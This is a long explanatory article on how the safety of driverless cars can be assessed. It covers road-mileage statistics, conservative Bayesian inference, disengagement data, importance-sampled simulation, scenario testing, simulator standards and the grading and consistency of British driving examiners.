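Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that a car is no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its failure rate to within 20 per cent, and how far to show that it is 20 per cent better than human drivers. The table gives their results at 95 per cent confidence.

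| Aim of the test | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a car 20% better than humans is better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Measuring the death rate takes so long because testers would have to see about 96 deaths before the estimate was precise enough. If a car really is 20 per cent better than human drivers, the mileage in the bottom row gives testers an 80 per cent chance of showing that it is better. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be only 50 per cent. Smaller differences take more driving to detect, so for a car that is 5 per cent better, the requirement rises to 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the same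 100 cars.

These distances are probably too short, since Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as a known, fixed number. It had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, mostly through better vehicle design. The human rate also includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile. Leaving them out lowers the rate, so the driverless car would have to be driven further. Crash statistics are also unreliable, since one study Kalra and Paddock cite suggests that as many as 60 per cent of crashes may go unreported.

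*Driving to Safety* concludes that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release and will need other methods too, such as simulation and accelerated testing. The conclusion is strongest for deaths, since a few million miles can provide useful evidence about crashes and injuries. The report's estimates in years all assume a fleet of 100 cars. A commercial fleet of thousands would cover the distance far sooner, but a company can run one only after an authority has allowed the cars on the road.

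### Conservative Bayesian inference

By the time a car is tested on public roads, engineers have simulated it and checked its parts, so they have some idea of how safe it is. *Bayesian inference* can include this knowledge in the calculation. The assessor starts with a *prior*, the probability of each possible failure rate before the test, and then revises it using the results.

A full prior is a curve that gives a probability to every possible accident rate, and assessors usually choose a curve that makes the mathematics easy. Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, used the gamma distribution, which works like a record of earlier testing. If the assessor expects half an accident per unit of testing, with a variance of 0.1, the prior is equivalent to 2.5 accidents in five units of testing. Morton and colleagues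 found that strong earlier evidence of a low accident rate reduces the testing a manufacturer needs, but evidence that the rate is only just below the limit can increase it, unless the assessor is very sure of that evidence.

Zhao and colleagues object that a whole prior curve contains claims for which the assessor has no evidence. This does little harm with plenty of data, but with one failure or none, the unsupported parts can decide the result. They propose *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only what the evidence supports. Of all the priors that fit those statements, the method then finds the one least favourable to the car.

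Let *X* be the car's unknown rate of deaths per mile. The assessor makes two statements:

- The developers aimed for a rate of *ε* or better, and the assessor's confidence that they achieved it is *θ*. In symbols, Pr(*X* ≤ *ε*) = *θ*.
- No car can be better than some floor *f*, because tyres and engines occasionally fail however good the software is. In symbols, Pr(*X* ≥ *f*) = 1.

Infinitely many priors fit these two statements. The theorem says that the worst of them puts all its weight on just two rates. It gives weight *θ* to a rate *x*₁ that meets the goal and weight 1 − *θ* to a rate *x*₂ that misses it. After *k* deaths in *n* miles, the assessor's confidence that the true rate is no worse than *p* is then at least

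*θL*₁ / (*θL*₁ + (1 − *θ*)*L*₂), where *L*ᵢ = *x*ᵢᵏ(1 − *x*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Each *L* is the chance that a car with that failure rate would produce that exact test record. The formula holds when *p* is above the goal *ε*. For a claim stricter than the goal, the guaranteed confidence is zero however far the car drives, because the assessor gave no reason to believe that the car is better than its goal.

If nobody dies, the worst case is easy to picture. A sceptic supposes that a good car only just meets the goal, so *x*₁ = *ε*, and that a bad car is only just worse than *p*, so *x*₂ is practically *p*. A bad car of this kind is the hardest to catch. Setting the confidence at 95 per cent and solving for the distance gives

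*n* ≈ ln(19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*) / (*p* − *ε*)

Zhao and colleagues set *p* to the human death rate, the goal *ε* to a hundredth of that rate, and the lower limit on the car's death rate to one death in 10¹⁵ miles. An assessor who is 90 per cent confident beforehand that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death. One who is 10 per cent confident needs 476 million, and one who is 50 per cent confident needs 273 million, almost the same as under the 3/*p* rule.

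The assessors need different amounts of evidence because they start from different odds. Confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1. The assessor with 90 per cent confidence already has odds of 9 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double them. Sixty-nine million miles are enough, because a good car would almost certainly complete them without trouble and a car just worse than human drivers would do so less than half the time. The doubtful assessor starts at odds of 1 to 9 and needs evidence that is 171 times as likely to come from a good car as from a bad one.

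After one death, the sceptic can suppose that a good car's death rate is right at the floor, which would make the death strong evidence that the car is bad. By the formula, the required distance then rises from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion, far more than the 435 million of the simpler calculation. This figure also depends heavily on the floor, which has no effect while there are no deaths. If the assessor sets the floor at one death in 10¹² miles instead of 10¹⁵, the requirement drops to about 920 million miles. The assessor would have to defend the choice of floor with statistics on mechanical failures.

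Which prior is conservative also depends on the claim. The prior that is worst for a claim about the maximum death rate is not the worst for a claim about the average rate. Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor who uses the worst-case prior for one claim to assess the other gets a result that is too optimistic.

### New software and new cities

All these calculations assume a constant failure rate, but new software or a move to a new city may change that rate. Discarding the miles driven before such a change seems wasteful, but counting them in full assumes that the failure rate did not rise.

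Zhao and colleagues extended their method to this case by adding another belief, the assessor's confidence *φ* that the new version (or the new city) is no more dangerous than the old. If *φ* is 100 per cent, the old miles count in full. Nevada treats old evidence in much the same way, since its certificates stay the same when a model gets new software.

Even smaller doubts about the new version add millions of miles of testing. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show at 95 per cent confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. The new version must still drive about 19 million miles itself if the assessor is 99 per cent confident that it is no worse than the old one, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80 per cent confident.

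The 170 million looks absurd, because the old version had to drive only 69 million miles and had no predecessor to vouch for it. An assessor might reasonably want to ignore the old version and start again. The explanation lies in the worst prior, which in this case covers three possibilities:

- **Both versions meet the goal (70 per cent).**
- **Both are just worse than human drivers (10 per cent).** This is the assessor's original doubt about the old version.
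- **The old version is almost perfect, and the new one is just worse than human drivers (20 per cent).** This is the doubt about the change.

The old version's clean record is evidence against both versions being unsafe, but it is no evidence against only the new one being unsafe, since an almost perfect old version would have had a clean record anyway. Only miles driven by the new version can remove that doubt.

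The comparison with 69 million miles is also unfair, because that figure assumes the assessor is 90 per cent confident beforehand that the car meets the goal. The assessor had that much confidence in the old version but, in the worst case, has only 70 per cent confidence in the new one. With prior confidence of 70 per cent and no earlier miles, a car would have to drive about 194 million miles, so the old version's record helps only a little.

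A longer record for the old version eventually counts against the new one. At 99 per cent confidence in the change, about 93 million trouble-free miles in the old version would be enough to clear the new one without any further driving. Beyond roughly 14 billion miles, the new version would again need test driving of its own. A record that long suggests that the old version was almost perfect, and in the sceptic's story that is exactly when the new one is bad. Testing is unlikely to reach that point, but the result shows how little the method assumes. An assessor who could show that both versions rely on the same simple emergency-braking system would have grounds to reject the sceptic's story.

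### Why falling disengagement counts are not safety evidence

Companies that want quicker evidence have often used *disengagements*, the occasions when a test car's automated system hands control to the human safety driver or the driver takes over. Disengagements are much more common than crashes, and their number per mile has tended to fall as the technology has matured. When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020, companies testing on public roads had to report them, and the records were public.

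Some disengagements are near misses, and engineers can learn a lot from them. But a count of disengagements doesn't separate good driving from bad. A safety driver may take over because the ride is uncomfortable or the traffic looks unfamiliar, even though the car would have coped. The count also omits real dangers that the driver doesn't notice and that pass harmlessly by luck.

After watching the car drive well for months, drivers also trust it more and pay less attention, so they may not step in when it makes a mistake. The number of takeovers can then fall partly because supervision has got worse. If regulators reward low numbers, a company can also improve its figures by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

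Even if every disengagement is a real danger, a falling trend may not hold for the latest version, which is the one an authority has to approve. Anyone who extends the trend is assuming that the latest update continued it. If that update made the car much more dangerous, the forecast would stay the same until failures started. Littlewood and Strigini raised this problem of the bad fix in 1993. Machine learning makes a bad fix harder to rule out because retraining can change behaviour in ways that nobody intended.

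Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data. They checked past forecasts against what happened and used the results to correct later ones. They recommend the corrected forecasts for planning tests, but call disengagements per mile a wrong and potentially dangerous measure of safety.

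### What missing detail does to a safety claim

Test records often omit details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines what happens when a log records a failure but not its type. Its example is a safety monitor that checks each manoeuvre the driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger.

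If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, it can take a lot of work to find out whether the braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what the car and everyone around it would have done if the monitor hadn't braked. They usually do this by simulation, so their answer depends on the simulation they use.

Salako and Muhammad gave their assessor 90 per cent prior confidence that the monitor fails no more than about once in 9 billion decisions. The missing labels make no difference as long as the monitor never fails, since there is nothing to label, but they can matter a great deal after a single failure. Suppose the monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who doesn't know the type of failure would conclude that roughly 10 billion more correct decisions restore the original confidence, while one who knows the type would need about 10 trillion.

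Surprisingly, the assessor is more optimistic when they know less about a failure, because the sceptic has less detail to use against the monitor. If the failure is known to be a missed danger, the sceptic can suppose that a good monitor hardly ever misses one, even if it sometimes raises a false alarm. The failure then counts heavily against this monitor. The sceptic can't make this argument if the failure isn't labelled as a missed danger or a false alarm.

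In the extreme case, the assessor has evidence that every monitor fails occasionally but no evidence that every monitor makes both kinds of error. The sceptic can then suppose that a good monitor never makes the error just observed, and no number of later successes will restore the lost confidence. Salako and Muhammad deal with missing labels by calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest. With two unlabelled failures, the assessor would calculate it for two false alarms, for two missed dangers, and for one of each.

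They also examined the assumption that each decision is independent of the last. Real traffic may include long easy stretches in which even a poor monitor makes no mistakes. If the assessor has some doubt about independence, a lengthening run of successes first raises the guaranteed confidence and then lowers it towards zero, because the run begins to look like one of those easy stretches. How soon the confidence falls depends on how large the doubt is. The same objection applies to the 3/*p* rule, under which a thousand miles on one quiet motorway count as a thousand separate trials.

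The paper's numbers are illustrative. Salako and Muhammad do not convert the monitor's failures into crashes per mile, and they assume that any labels in the log are correct. But their result is directly relevant to the crash calculations above, which also lump different kinds of failure together.

### Does the prior carry the argument?

A critic can object that conservative Bayesian inference requires fewer miles because of what the assessor believed at the start, and the formula supports this objection. An assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence already puts the odds at nine to one that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and the 69 million miles only double those odds. With 95 per cent prior confidence, the formula requires no driving.

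Zhao and colleagues reply that the prior has to come from evidence that other people can examine. If the car has a simple safety monitor that doesn't use machine learning, the assessor can check how many similar monitors, verified in the same way, were free of dangerous faults. Failure-free simulation can add to the confidence. The assessor also has to state this belief as a number, whereas a curve chosen for convenience contains assumptions that few readers would notice. If the prior belief is weak, the test has to be longer than the 3/*p* rule requires.

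This is a good answer to the charge that the method hides its assumptions, but it doesn't show that anyone can justify 90 per cent confidence in such an ambitious goal. Driverless cars have little of the history this reply depends on, and a car driven by a single trained network has less conventional engineering to verify. Zhao and colleagues accept that finding sufficiently strong grounds for such priors "requires investigation".

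One of them, Strigini (2025), has since observed in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that the expensive analyses behind claims of very low accident rates "are so often wrong", and that human wickedness isn't the issue. If four in five such analyses turned out to be right, an assessor who relied on one could justify a prior of at most 80 per cent, and the 69 million miles would become 144 million.

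The dispute matters less when the requirements are modest. If a farm or factory vehicle is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles and its design goal is once in 10,000, an assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence needs fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure. An assessor who distrusts the prior can use the 3/*p* rule instead, which requires 3,000 miles.

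## Can simulation and deliberately hard tests replace those miles?

Operational testing takes hundreds of millions of miles because almost every mile is uneventful. *Accelerated testing* can cut the driving needed by a factor of thousands. It makes dangerous situations more common than they are in real traffic, then corrects for this with a statistical method called *importance sampling*. Testers mostly do this in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody and computers can run many trips at once. The result is reliable only if the testers know how often each danger occurs in real traffic and the simulator reproduces real driving accurately.

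### How importance sampling works

In an invented example, a dangerous cut-in occurs on one real trip in 10,000. The car being tested crashes in one in ten of those cut-ins and never otherwise, so its true crash rate is one in 100,000 trips. To measure that rate to within 20 per cent, a tester needs to see about 96 crashes, which would take about 9.6 million trips in ordinary simulated traffic.

The tester now changes the simulator so that half of all trips include the cut-in. Crashes become 5,000 times more frequent, so a raw count would overstate the car's crash rate by the same factor. To correct for this, the tester multiplies each crash by a *weight*, which is the real probability of that kind of trip divided by its probability in the test.

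| Kind of trip | Real probability | Test probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the cut-in | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Ordinary | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 1.9998 |

In general, if a trip *x* has probability *P*(*x*) in real traffic and *q*(*x*) in the test, the estimated crash rate after *n* test trips is

(1/*n*) × Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

where *I* is 1 if the trip ended in a crash and 0 if it didn't. In 2,000 test trips, the car would meet about 1,000 cut-ins and crash in about 100 of them. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 2,000, or one in 100,000, which is correct. About 1,800 trips give the same precision as 9.6 million did before.

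If the weight is wrong, the estimated crash rate is wrong too. Suppose the cut-in occurs on one trip in 2,000, but the tester believes it occurs on one in 10,000. The weight is then a fifth of what it should be, and so is the estimated crash rate. More runs don't help, because they only narrow the margin of error around the wrong number.

Dangers that the tester didn't think of cause a different problem. Suppose the car also has an unrelated fault that makes it crash on one ordinary trip in 50,000. The true rate is now three in 100,000, but a test with 1,000 ordinary trips would miss this fault 98 per cent of the time. If the fault does cause a crash during the test, that single crash has a weight of almost 2 and raises the estimate to about 100 in 100,000. Statisticians call the method *unbiased* because such errors average out over many repetitions of the test, but a certifier usually has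 the results of only one repetition.

### The Driving Intelligence Test

The Michigan researchers who designed the Driver Licensing Test use importance sampling in its companion, the Driving Intelligence Test. The car drives whole laps of a simulated Mcity, which has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts, and the traffic is different on every lap. The method comes from the same group's earlier paper, *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, published in Nature in 2023. Feng and colleagues trained hostile vehicles by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. They used only the moments that mattered for safety, since most driving contains no information about crashes.

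Liu and colleagues built the traffic from standard formulas for following another car and changing lanes, taking the car-following settings from two collections of recorded driving. These formulas never produce a crash, so the researchers gave every simulated driver a small chance, at each moment, of failing to notice nearby cars, lights or signs for a while. They adjusted these chances until the crashes matched Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021.

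The simulated drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers had tuned the model to the same records. They also had no measurements of ordinary traffic at the site, such as its density or the waiting times at lights, to check the simulation against.

The next step is to insert hostile manoeuvres. At each moment, the program lists what every nearby vehicle might do next. For each action, it multiplies the probability that a human driver would do it by the estimated probability that it would cause a crash with the tested car. The testers can't see how that car makes decisions, so they estimate the crash probability with a model of a human driver in its place. The program then adds up the results for each vehicle. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the attacker, and the others carry on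 as normal.

The program then makes the attacker's dangerous action 3,000 times more likely, up to a ceiling of 10 per cent at intersections and 1 per cent elsewhere. For example, an action with a real probability of one in a million has a probability of three in 1,000 in the test. If the action happens, the program divides the weight of that lap by 3,000. Misjudging which actions are dangerous mostly makes the test less efficient, but misjudging how often people do them makes the weights, and therefore the crash rate, wrong.

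A lap ends when the car crashes or gets back to the start. The researchers ran about 3,500 laps of Autoware, which took about 936 hours on several cloud servers. They counted every crash and graded its severity by the difference in speed at impact. They left out laps on which the simulator or the car behaved abnormally, for example when the car got stuck. The crash rate therefore doesn't reflect stuck cars, which would block traffic on a real road.

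Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of three per million. The comparison is a little unfair to Autoware, since the test counts impacts below 5 miles per hour and many minor human crashes go unrecorded. But even if 60 per cent of all human crashes went unrecorded, the highest estimate that Kalra and Paddock cite, Autoware would still crash about 400 times as often. The test was also easy in some ways, since it simulated only dry, daytime conditions and the researchers again gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users.

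Ordinary simulation would have produced 96 crashes in about 32,000 miles with a driver this bad, so accelerated testing was hardly necessary. A car as safe as a human would take about 32 million miles to crash that often, so importance sampling would save the most miles in testing such a car. The Autoware trial doesn't establish how accurate the method would be there, because the car's few crashes might come from faults that the hostile manoeuvres don't provoke.

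The test also exposed specific faults, including some that the researchers had not known to look for:

- **Getting stuck in a roundabout.** When another car edged in at one particular relative position, Autoware began to plan a new path and then stopped for good. The researchers reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it.
- **Insisting on priority.** As in the Driver Licensing Test, Autoware crashed with cars that pushed in when it had priority, because it reacted only once they were in its path.
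- **Stopping on green.** While turning left on a green light, Autoware stopped in the junction for a car approaching from the side. That car had a red light, but Autoware's prediction software didn't take traffic lights into account. Autoware's manual already listed this limitation, so it was new only to the testers.

The roundabout fault is the best argument for testing whole trips. It depended on such a precise arrangement of the two cars that a tester working from a list of scenarios would probably have missed it.

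The researchers also ran laps with a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, alone on the Mcity track. A computer supplied virtual traffic and synchronised it with the car and the track's traffic lights. In one run, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed but still "hit" it. The researchers saw the same kinds of crashes as in simulation, but drove too few laps to estimate a crash rate.

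### Searching for failures

Engineers who want to fix a car need examples of crashes rather than its crash rate, and they can get those examples faster by searching for them. One search method is *adaptive stress testing*, which Kochenderfer and colleagues applied to driverless cars in 2018. A program controls disturbances to the tested car, such as pedestrians' movements and sensor noise. It gets a reward for causing a crash and a penalty for each unlikely step, so over many runs it finds the most probable ways of making the car fail. The penalty matters because engineers learn more from a crash caused by a pedestrian who hesitates than from one caused by a pedestrian who sprints at the car.

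A search for crashes doesn't measure how often the car fails. If it finds 50 crashes in 1,000 runs, that doesn't mean the car fails 5 per cent of the time, because the program steered later runs towards situations that had nearly caused a crash. A better program would find more crashes in the same car. Importance sampling can correct for hostile traffic because the tester knows the probability of every action in the test, but an ordinary search doesn't record those probabilities. If a search finds no crashes, the car may be safe or the search may be poor.

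In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) likewise want assessors to separate evidence that a test campaign can find failures from evidence about how often failures will happen on the road.

### What a catalogue of passed scenarios can support

In much scenario testing, testers work through a catalogue of situations and stop when they have covered it, without using importance sampling or a search. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that even if a car passes every test in the catalogue, the tester still won't know the most important thing, which is how likely it is to crash on its next trip. Coverage is also a poor stopping rule, because it depends on how finely the tester divides up speeds and distances.

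They define the quantity that a certifier needs as the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from real use. If the catalogue divides real driving into separate kinds of scenario, this overall probability is

*θ* = *θ*₁*w*₁ + *θ*₂*w*₂ + … + *θₙwₙ*

where *θ*ᵢ is the probability of failure in scenario *i* and *w*ᵢ is that scenario's share of real driving. The shares are the operational profile. An invented example with three scenarios shows how much they matter:

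| Scenario | Chance of failure | Share in a suburb | Share in a city centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 86% |
| Responding to a cut-in | 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 9% |
| Turning left across traffic | 1 in 100 | 1% | 5% |
| **Overall** | | **1.2 in 10,000** | **5.2 in 10,000** |

The car and its test results are the same in both places, but it fails more than four times as often in the city centre.

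A catalogue can therefore support a claim about failure probability if the tester knows each scenario's share and has a sound estimate of the failure probability within it. To get that estimate, the tester has to draw the cases at random from real driving or weight them as in importance sampling. Autoware's 40 correct responses to traffic lights don't provide one, because the researchers chose the cases to cover a range of situations. Even if the 40 cases had been random, they would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that Autoware gets fewer than about 7 per cent of lights wrong.

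The catalogue also has to be complete. If 1 per cent of real encounters fit none of its scenarios, a car that passed every test could still fail in up to 1 per cent of encounters.

Defenders of scenario testing can reply that its purpose is to find faults for engineers to fix, which makes the car safer even if nobody can calculate by how much. Zhao and colleagues agree that it can do this well, but show that random driving sometimes works better. In their simplest model, the car has one fault, and engineers remove it completely if a test reveals it.

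Suppose the catalogue has 20 scenarios and the tester runs 50 cases of each, 1,000 in all. The fault causes a failure in 2 per cent of cases in one scenario and never appears in the others. The tester has a 36 per cent chance of missing it. If that scenario makes up 1 per cent of real driving, 1,000 random encounters would include it only about ten times, and the tester would miss the fault 82 per cent of the time, so the catalogue is better. If the scenario makes up 30 per cent of real driving, a tester using random encounters would miss the fault only 0.2 per cent of the time. The catalogue is then much worse, because the tester runs 950 of its cases in scenarios where the fault can't appear.

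The catalogue is better than real driving at finding a fault when the scenario that triggers it is more common in the test than on the road, but the faults it is best at finding cause failures least often. A study of large IBM systems found that over 60 per cent of faults were "5,000-year bugs", which would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Engineers could fix many such faults and hardly change the failure rate. A rare fault can still be worth fixing if it kills people, so a tester should consider severity as well as frequency.

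### How a simulator earns trust

All of these methods can give the wrong answer if the simulator is inaccurate. Lambertenghi and colleagues call it *false confidence* when a car passes in simulation but would fail on the road, and a *false alarm* when it fails in simulation but would pass in reality. False alarms waste engineers' time, while false confidence can put a dangerous car into service.

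The obvious way to check a simulator is to compare its runs with real ones. Zhao and colleagues propose a test that a simulator passes if its estimate of the failure probability is close enough to the estimate from road tests. In their illustration, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25 per cent). The tester wants 95 per cent confidence that the two probabilities differ by no more than two percentage points, but the data give only 83 per cent. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises this to 91 per cent. The simulator passes only after engineers improve it and it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9 per cent).

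The tester then runs 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and gets a near-miss rate of 2.83 per cent, with a margin of error of about 0.15 percentage points. That margin covers only chance variation between simulated runs. The simulator's error could still be as much as two percentage points, and more runs would not reduce it.

A tolerance of two percentage points is also far too loose for crashes, which happen a few times per million miles. There would almost certainly be no crashes in 500 road scenarios, so a simulator that never produced one would match the road perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't yet handle rare failures, and suggest combining such comparisons with evidence about the quality of the simulator's physics and how its makers developed it. For a claim about deaths, this again requires justifying a prior belief.

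Two estimates can also agree by accident, if the car fails in different situations in the simulator and on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend paired runs, in which testers run the same software in the same situation in simulation and in reality, and count how often the verdicts differ. The pairs should include borderline cases, where a small delay in braking would turn a pass into a failure.

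Such evidence seems to be scarce. The review sorts researchers' measures into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 of the 235 studies used more than one family, and only three used all four. Even a study that uses several may not show whether an error in the simulated camera image changes how the car drives and, in turn, the test's verdict. Outsiders can seldom check the work, because 80 per cent of the studies released no code, data or other materials.

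#### Simulated sensors

A simulator has to produce what the car's cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) would detect. Engineers can model the physics, such as how rain weakens a laser beam, or train a neural network to make simulated images look real. But a driving network can respond differently to two images that look alike to a person, so looking real isn't enough.

Replaying real recordings avoids this problem, but a recording doesn't change in response to what the car does. If the car under test brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the recording still shows the view from further down the road. A recording can therefore test whether the car detects a pedestrian, but not how the encounter would end.

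Testers can also bypass the sensors, as the Michigan researchers did. Lambertenghi and colleagues report that the safety-rating body Euro NCAP allows this within its virtual-testing procedure, which also requires physical checks.

#### Simulated people

The behaviour of simulated people affects importance sampling directly, because the weights come from the probability of each human action. A hostile manoeuvre usually takes several steps, so errors in these probabilities multiply. If the model overstates the probability of each of five steps by 10 per cent, the weight is 61 per cent too high.

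In the Michigan model, human drivers err only by failing to notice things. Inattention is a major cause of crashes, but drivers also misjudge gaps, lose their tempers and drive drunk. A model with only one cause of error can produce the right number of crashes without reproducing the moments before them, and the tested car has to respond to those moments.

Other researchers train simulated drivers on recordings of real traffic. Matching the recordings is a limited test of realism, because the car being tested may do something that no human driver in the recordings did, and the model then has to predict reactions that the recordings don't show. In the review, 50 studies dealt with the realism of traffic and only 12 with that of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. One group avoided simulating a pedestrian by putting a real one into a mixed-reality test.

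### An international standard for simulators

A certifier usually has to judge a simulator that the applicant chose and runs. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five approaches to this task and finds that they rely largely on what the supplier reports about its own models, which others have few ways to verify. The approaches also assess single models, but a driving simulator combines many, often from different companies that can't share their test data.

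In October 2026 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 34506, a scheme for qualifying the "virtual test environments" used to evaluate automated driving systems. WMG (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind. WMG is a University of Warwick department, and its professor Siddartha Khastgir co-led the work with Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada. The document is a Publicly Available Specification, which requires less agreement within ISO than a full International Standard.

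According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the scheme covers how well the simulator performs, how its developers built it, and how testers use it. It is meant to support the evidence that manufacturers submit under the UN's new regulation on automated driving, which requires them to show that their test environments are credible. How testers use a simulator needs separate assessment because even a good simulator can give misleading results in conditions for which nobody has checked it. For example, a simulator that matches the road on dry days may be useless for snow.

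The ISO (2026) document covers open-loop tests, in which the car's actions don't affect what happens next, and closed-loop tests, in which they do. It doesn't cover the performance of the driving system or the validation of individual models, such as those of sensors or vehicle dynamics. A maker with a qualified simulator therefore still has to show that its car drives safely and that its simulated camera is realistic.

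The standard may also need to change as simulators do. Wayve, which contributed to it, told Highways News that it hopes the document will expand to cover the latest simulation methods. Some of these use neural networks to generate the whole scene, including the sensor data and the other road users. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that testers must check such simulators against data that neither the simulator nor the car was trained on. Otherwise the car could pass because the simulator shares its mistakes.

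## How do human examiners judge skill that no checklist captures?

Simulations and track tests can count crashes and measure gaps, but they leave out much of what people mean by good driving, such as courtesy, anticipation and knowing when to go. Examiners of drivers, pilots and doctors mark qualities like these every day, using both written rules and judgement. Researchers have checked those judgements by having several examiners mark the same performance or having candidates take the same test twice.

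### How a British examiner grades a fault

The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) runs the British driving test. A learner drives on public roads for at least 30 minutes with the examiner in the passenger seat. Under DVSA's *Guide to assessment and marking*, the examiner starts from a defined outcome, such as looking properly before pulling out of a junction, and treats any departure from it as one of four grades of fault.

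| Grade | Meaning | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not worth recording | Insignificant departure | Turns the steering wheel while the car is standing still | None |
| Driving fault | Falls short of a safe and competent driver | Looks before pulling out but misjudges an approaching car, which slows down safely | Sixteen fail the test |
| Serious | Potentially dangerous, or breaks the law | Pulls out without looking effectively | One fails the test |
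| Dangerous | Actual danger | Pulls out without looking effectively, and the examiner has to act to avoid a collision | One fails the test |

Pulling out in front of another car can be a driving fault, a serious fault or a dangerous one, depending on how far the learner fell short of the required outcome and what was happening around them.

A learner who pulls out without looking commits a serious fault even if the road is empty. DVSA's *Car driving test* applies the same principle to parking, where the examiner judges whether the learner looked properly, even if no one was there. A test that counts only collisions would miss both faults. The examiner can usually tell whether a learner looked by watching their head, but a driverless car doesn't give that clue.

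DVSA gives examiners three questions to help them grade a fault. The first is whether the fault alone would justify a fail if the rest of the drive had been perfect. The second is whether the examiner could defend failing the learner for it if it were the sixteenth driving fault. Examiners ask this even about the first fault, which keeps trivial slips off the record. The third is what would have made the fault worse or better. For example, a learner who brushes the kerb when pulling up would have shown a much greater loss of control by mounting it. These questions make examiners compare a fault with milder and more serious versions, but examiners still have to judge the answers themselves.

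Whether hesitation at a junction counts as a fault depends on the circumstances. Suppose a learner waiting to turn onto a main road lets a five-second gap go by. The examiner will probably record nothing, since DVSA reminds examiners that most candidates are novices. If the learner then ignores a ten-second gap on a clear, dry day, that is probably a driving fault. If they sit through four such gaps while a queue builds up, the examiner could call it serious and fail them. DVSA considers hesitation unlikely to be dangerous unless it encourages other people to take risks, such as when an impatient driver behind swings round the learner into traffic.

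The times in seconds are invented, because DVSA gives none. Its example of a driving fault is not proceeding when it is "safe and correct" to do so, and its example of a serious fault is stopping and waiting when it is "safe and reasonable" to proceed. Nobody could tell the two apart from the wording alone, so the examiner has to judge how fast the traffic was moving, how far the learner could see and what a competent driver would have done. Drivers retaking the test after a ban are often better than learners at using gaps, and DVSA tells examiners not to penalise them for it.

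Vague as it is, this rule lets a British examiner fail a driver for excessive caution alone, which the Michigan competency test never does.

### Tacit knowledge

DVSA accepts that its guide "cannot include all of the situations" that may arise, and describes assessment as a skill that examiners learn in training. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of skill *tacit knowledge*, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. Cyclists stay upright by steering in curves that a formula can describe, but hardly any of them know the formula, and learning it wouldn't help a beginner to ride.

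If Polanyi is right, a longer rulebook will not turn a novice into a good examiner, because examiners learn from examples what the rules mean. British examiner training fits this view. *Driving Examiner Training*, from the Driving Standards Agency (DVSA's predecessor), describes a four-week course in which trainers spent much of the time acting out faults of every grade, which the new examiners then discussed.

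The argument explains how someone could recognise good driving without being able to define it, but it doesn't show that any particular examiner does, since people can be just as confident when they are wrong. Evidence for that comes from the test's reliability and validity. *Reliability* is how far the result stays the same when another examiner marks the performance or the candidate repeats the test. *Validity* is how well the result reflects what the test is meant to measure, which for drivers is mainly safety on the road.

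### What happened when learners took the test twice

In late 1998, learners at 20 British test centres took the driving test twice within a few days. Neither the learners nor the second examiners knew the first result until the second test was over. Baughan and Simpson's *Consistency of driving performance at the time of the L-test* presented early findings, and Baughan and Sexton's *Driving Tests* gave the results for 366 learners in 2001.

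Only 64 per cent of the learners got the same result both times. Twenty per cent failed and then passed, and 16 per cent passed and then failed. Of the 137 who passed the first test, 57 failed the second. If the examiners had assigned the same numbers of passes and fails at random, 52 per cent of the results would have matched, so the test was only moderately more consistent than chance.

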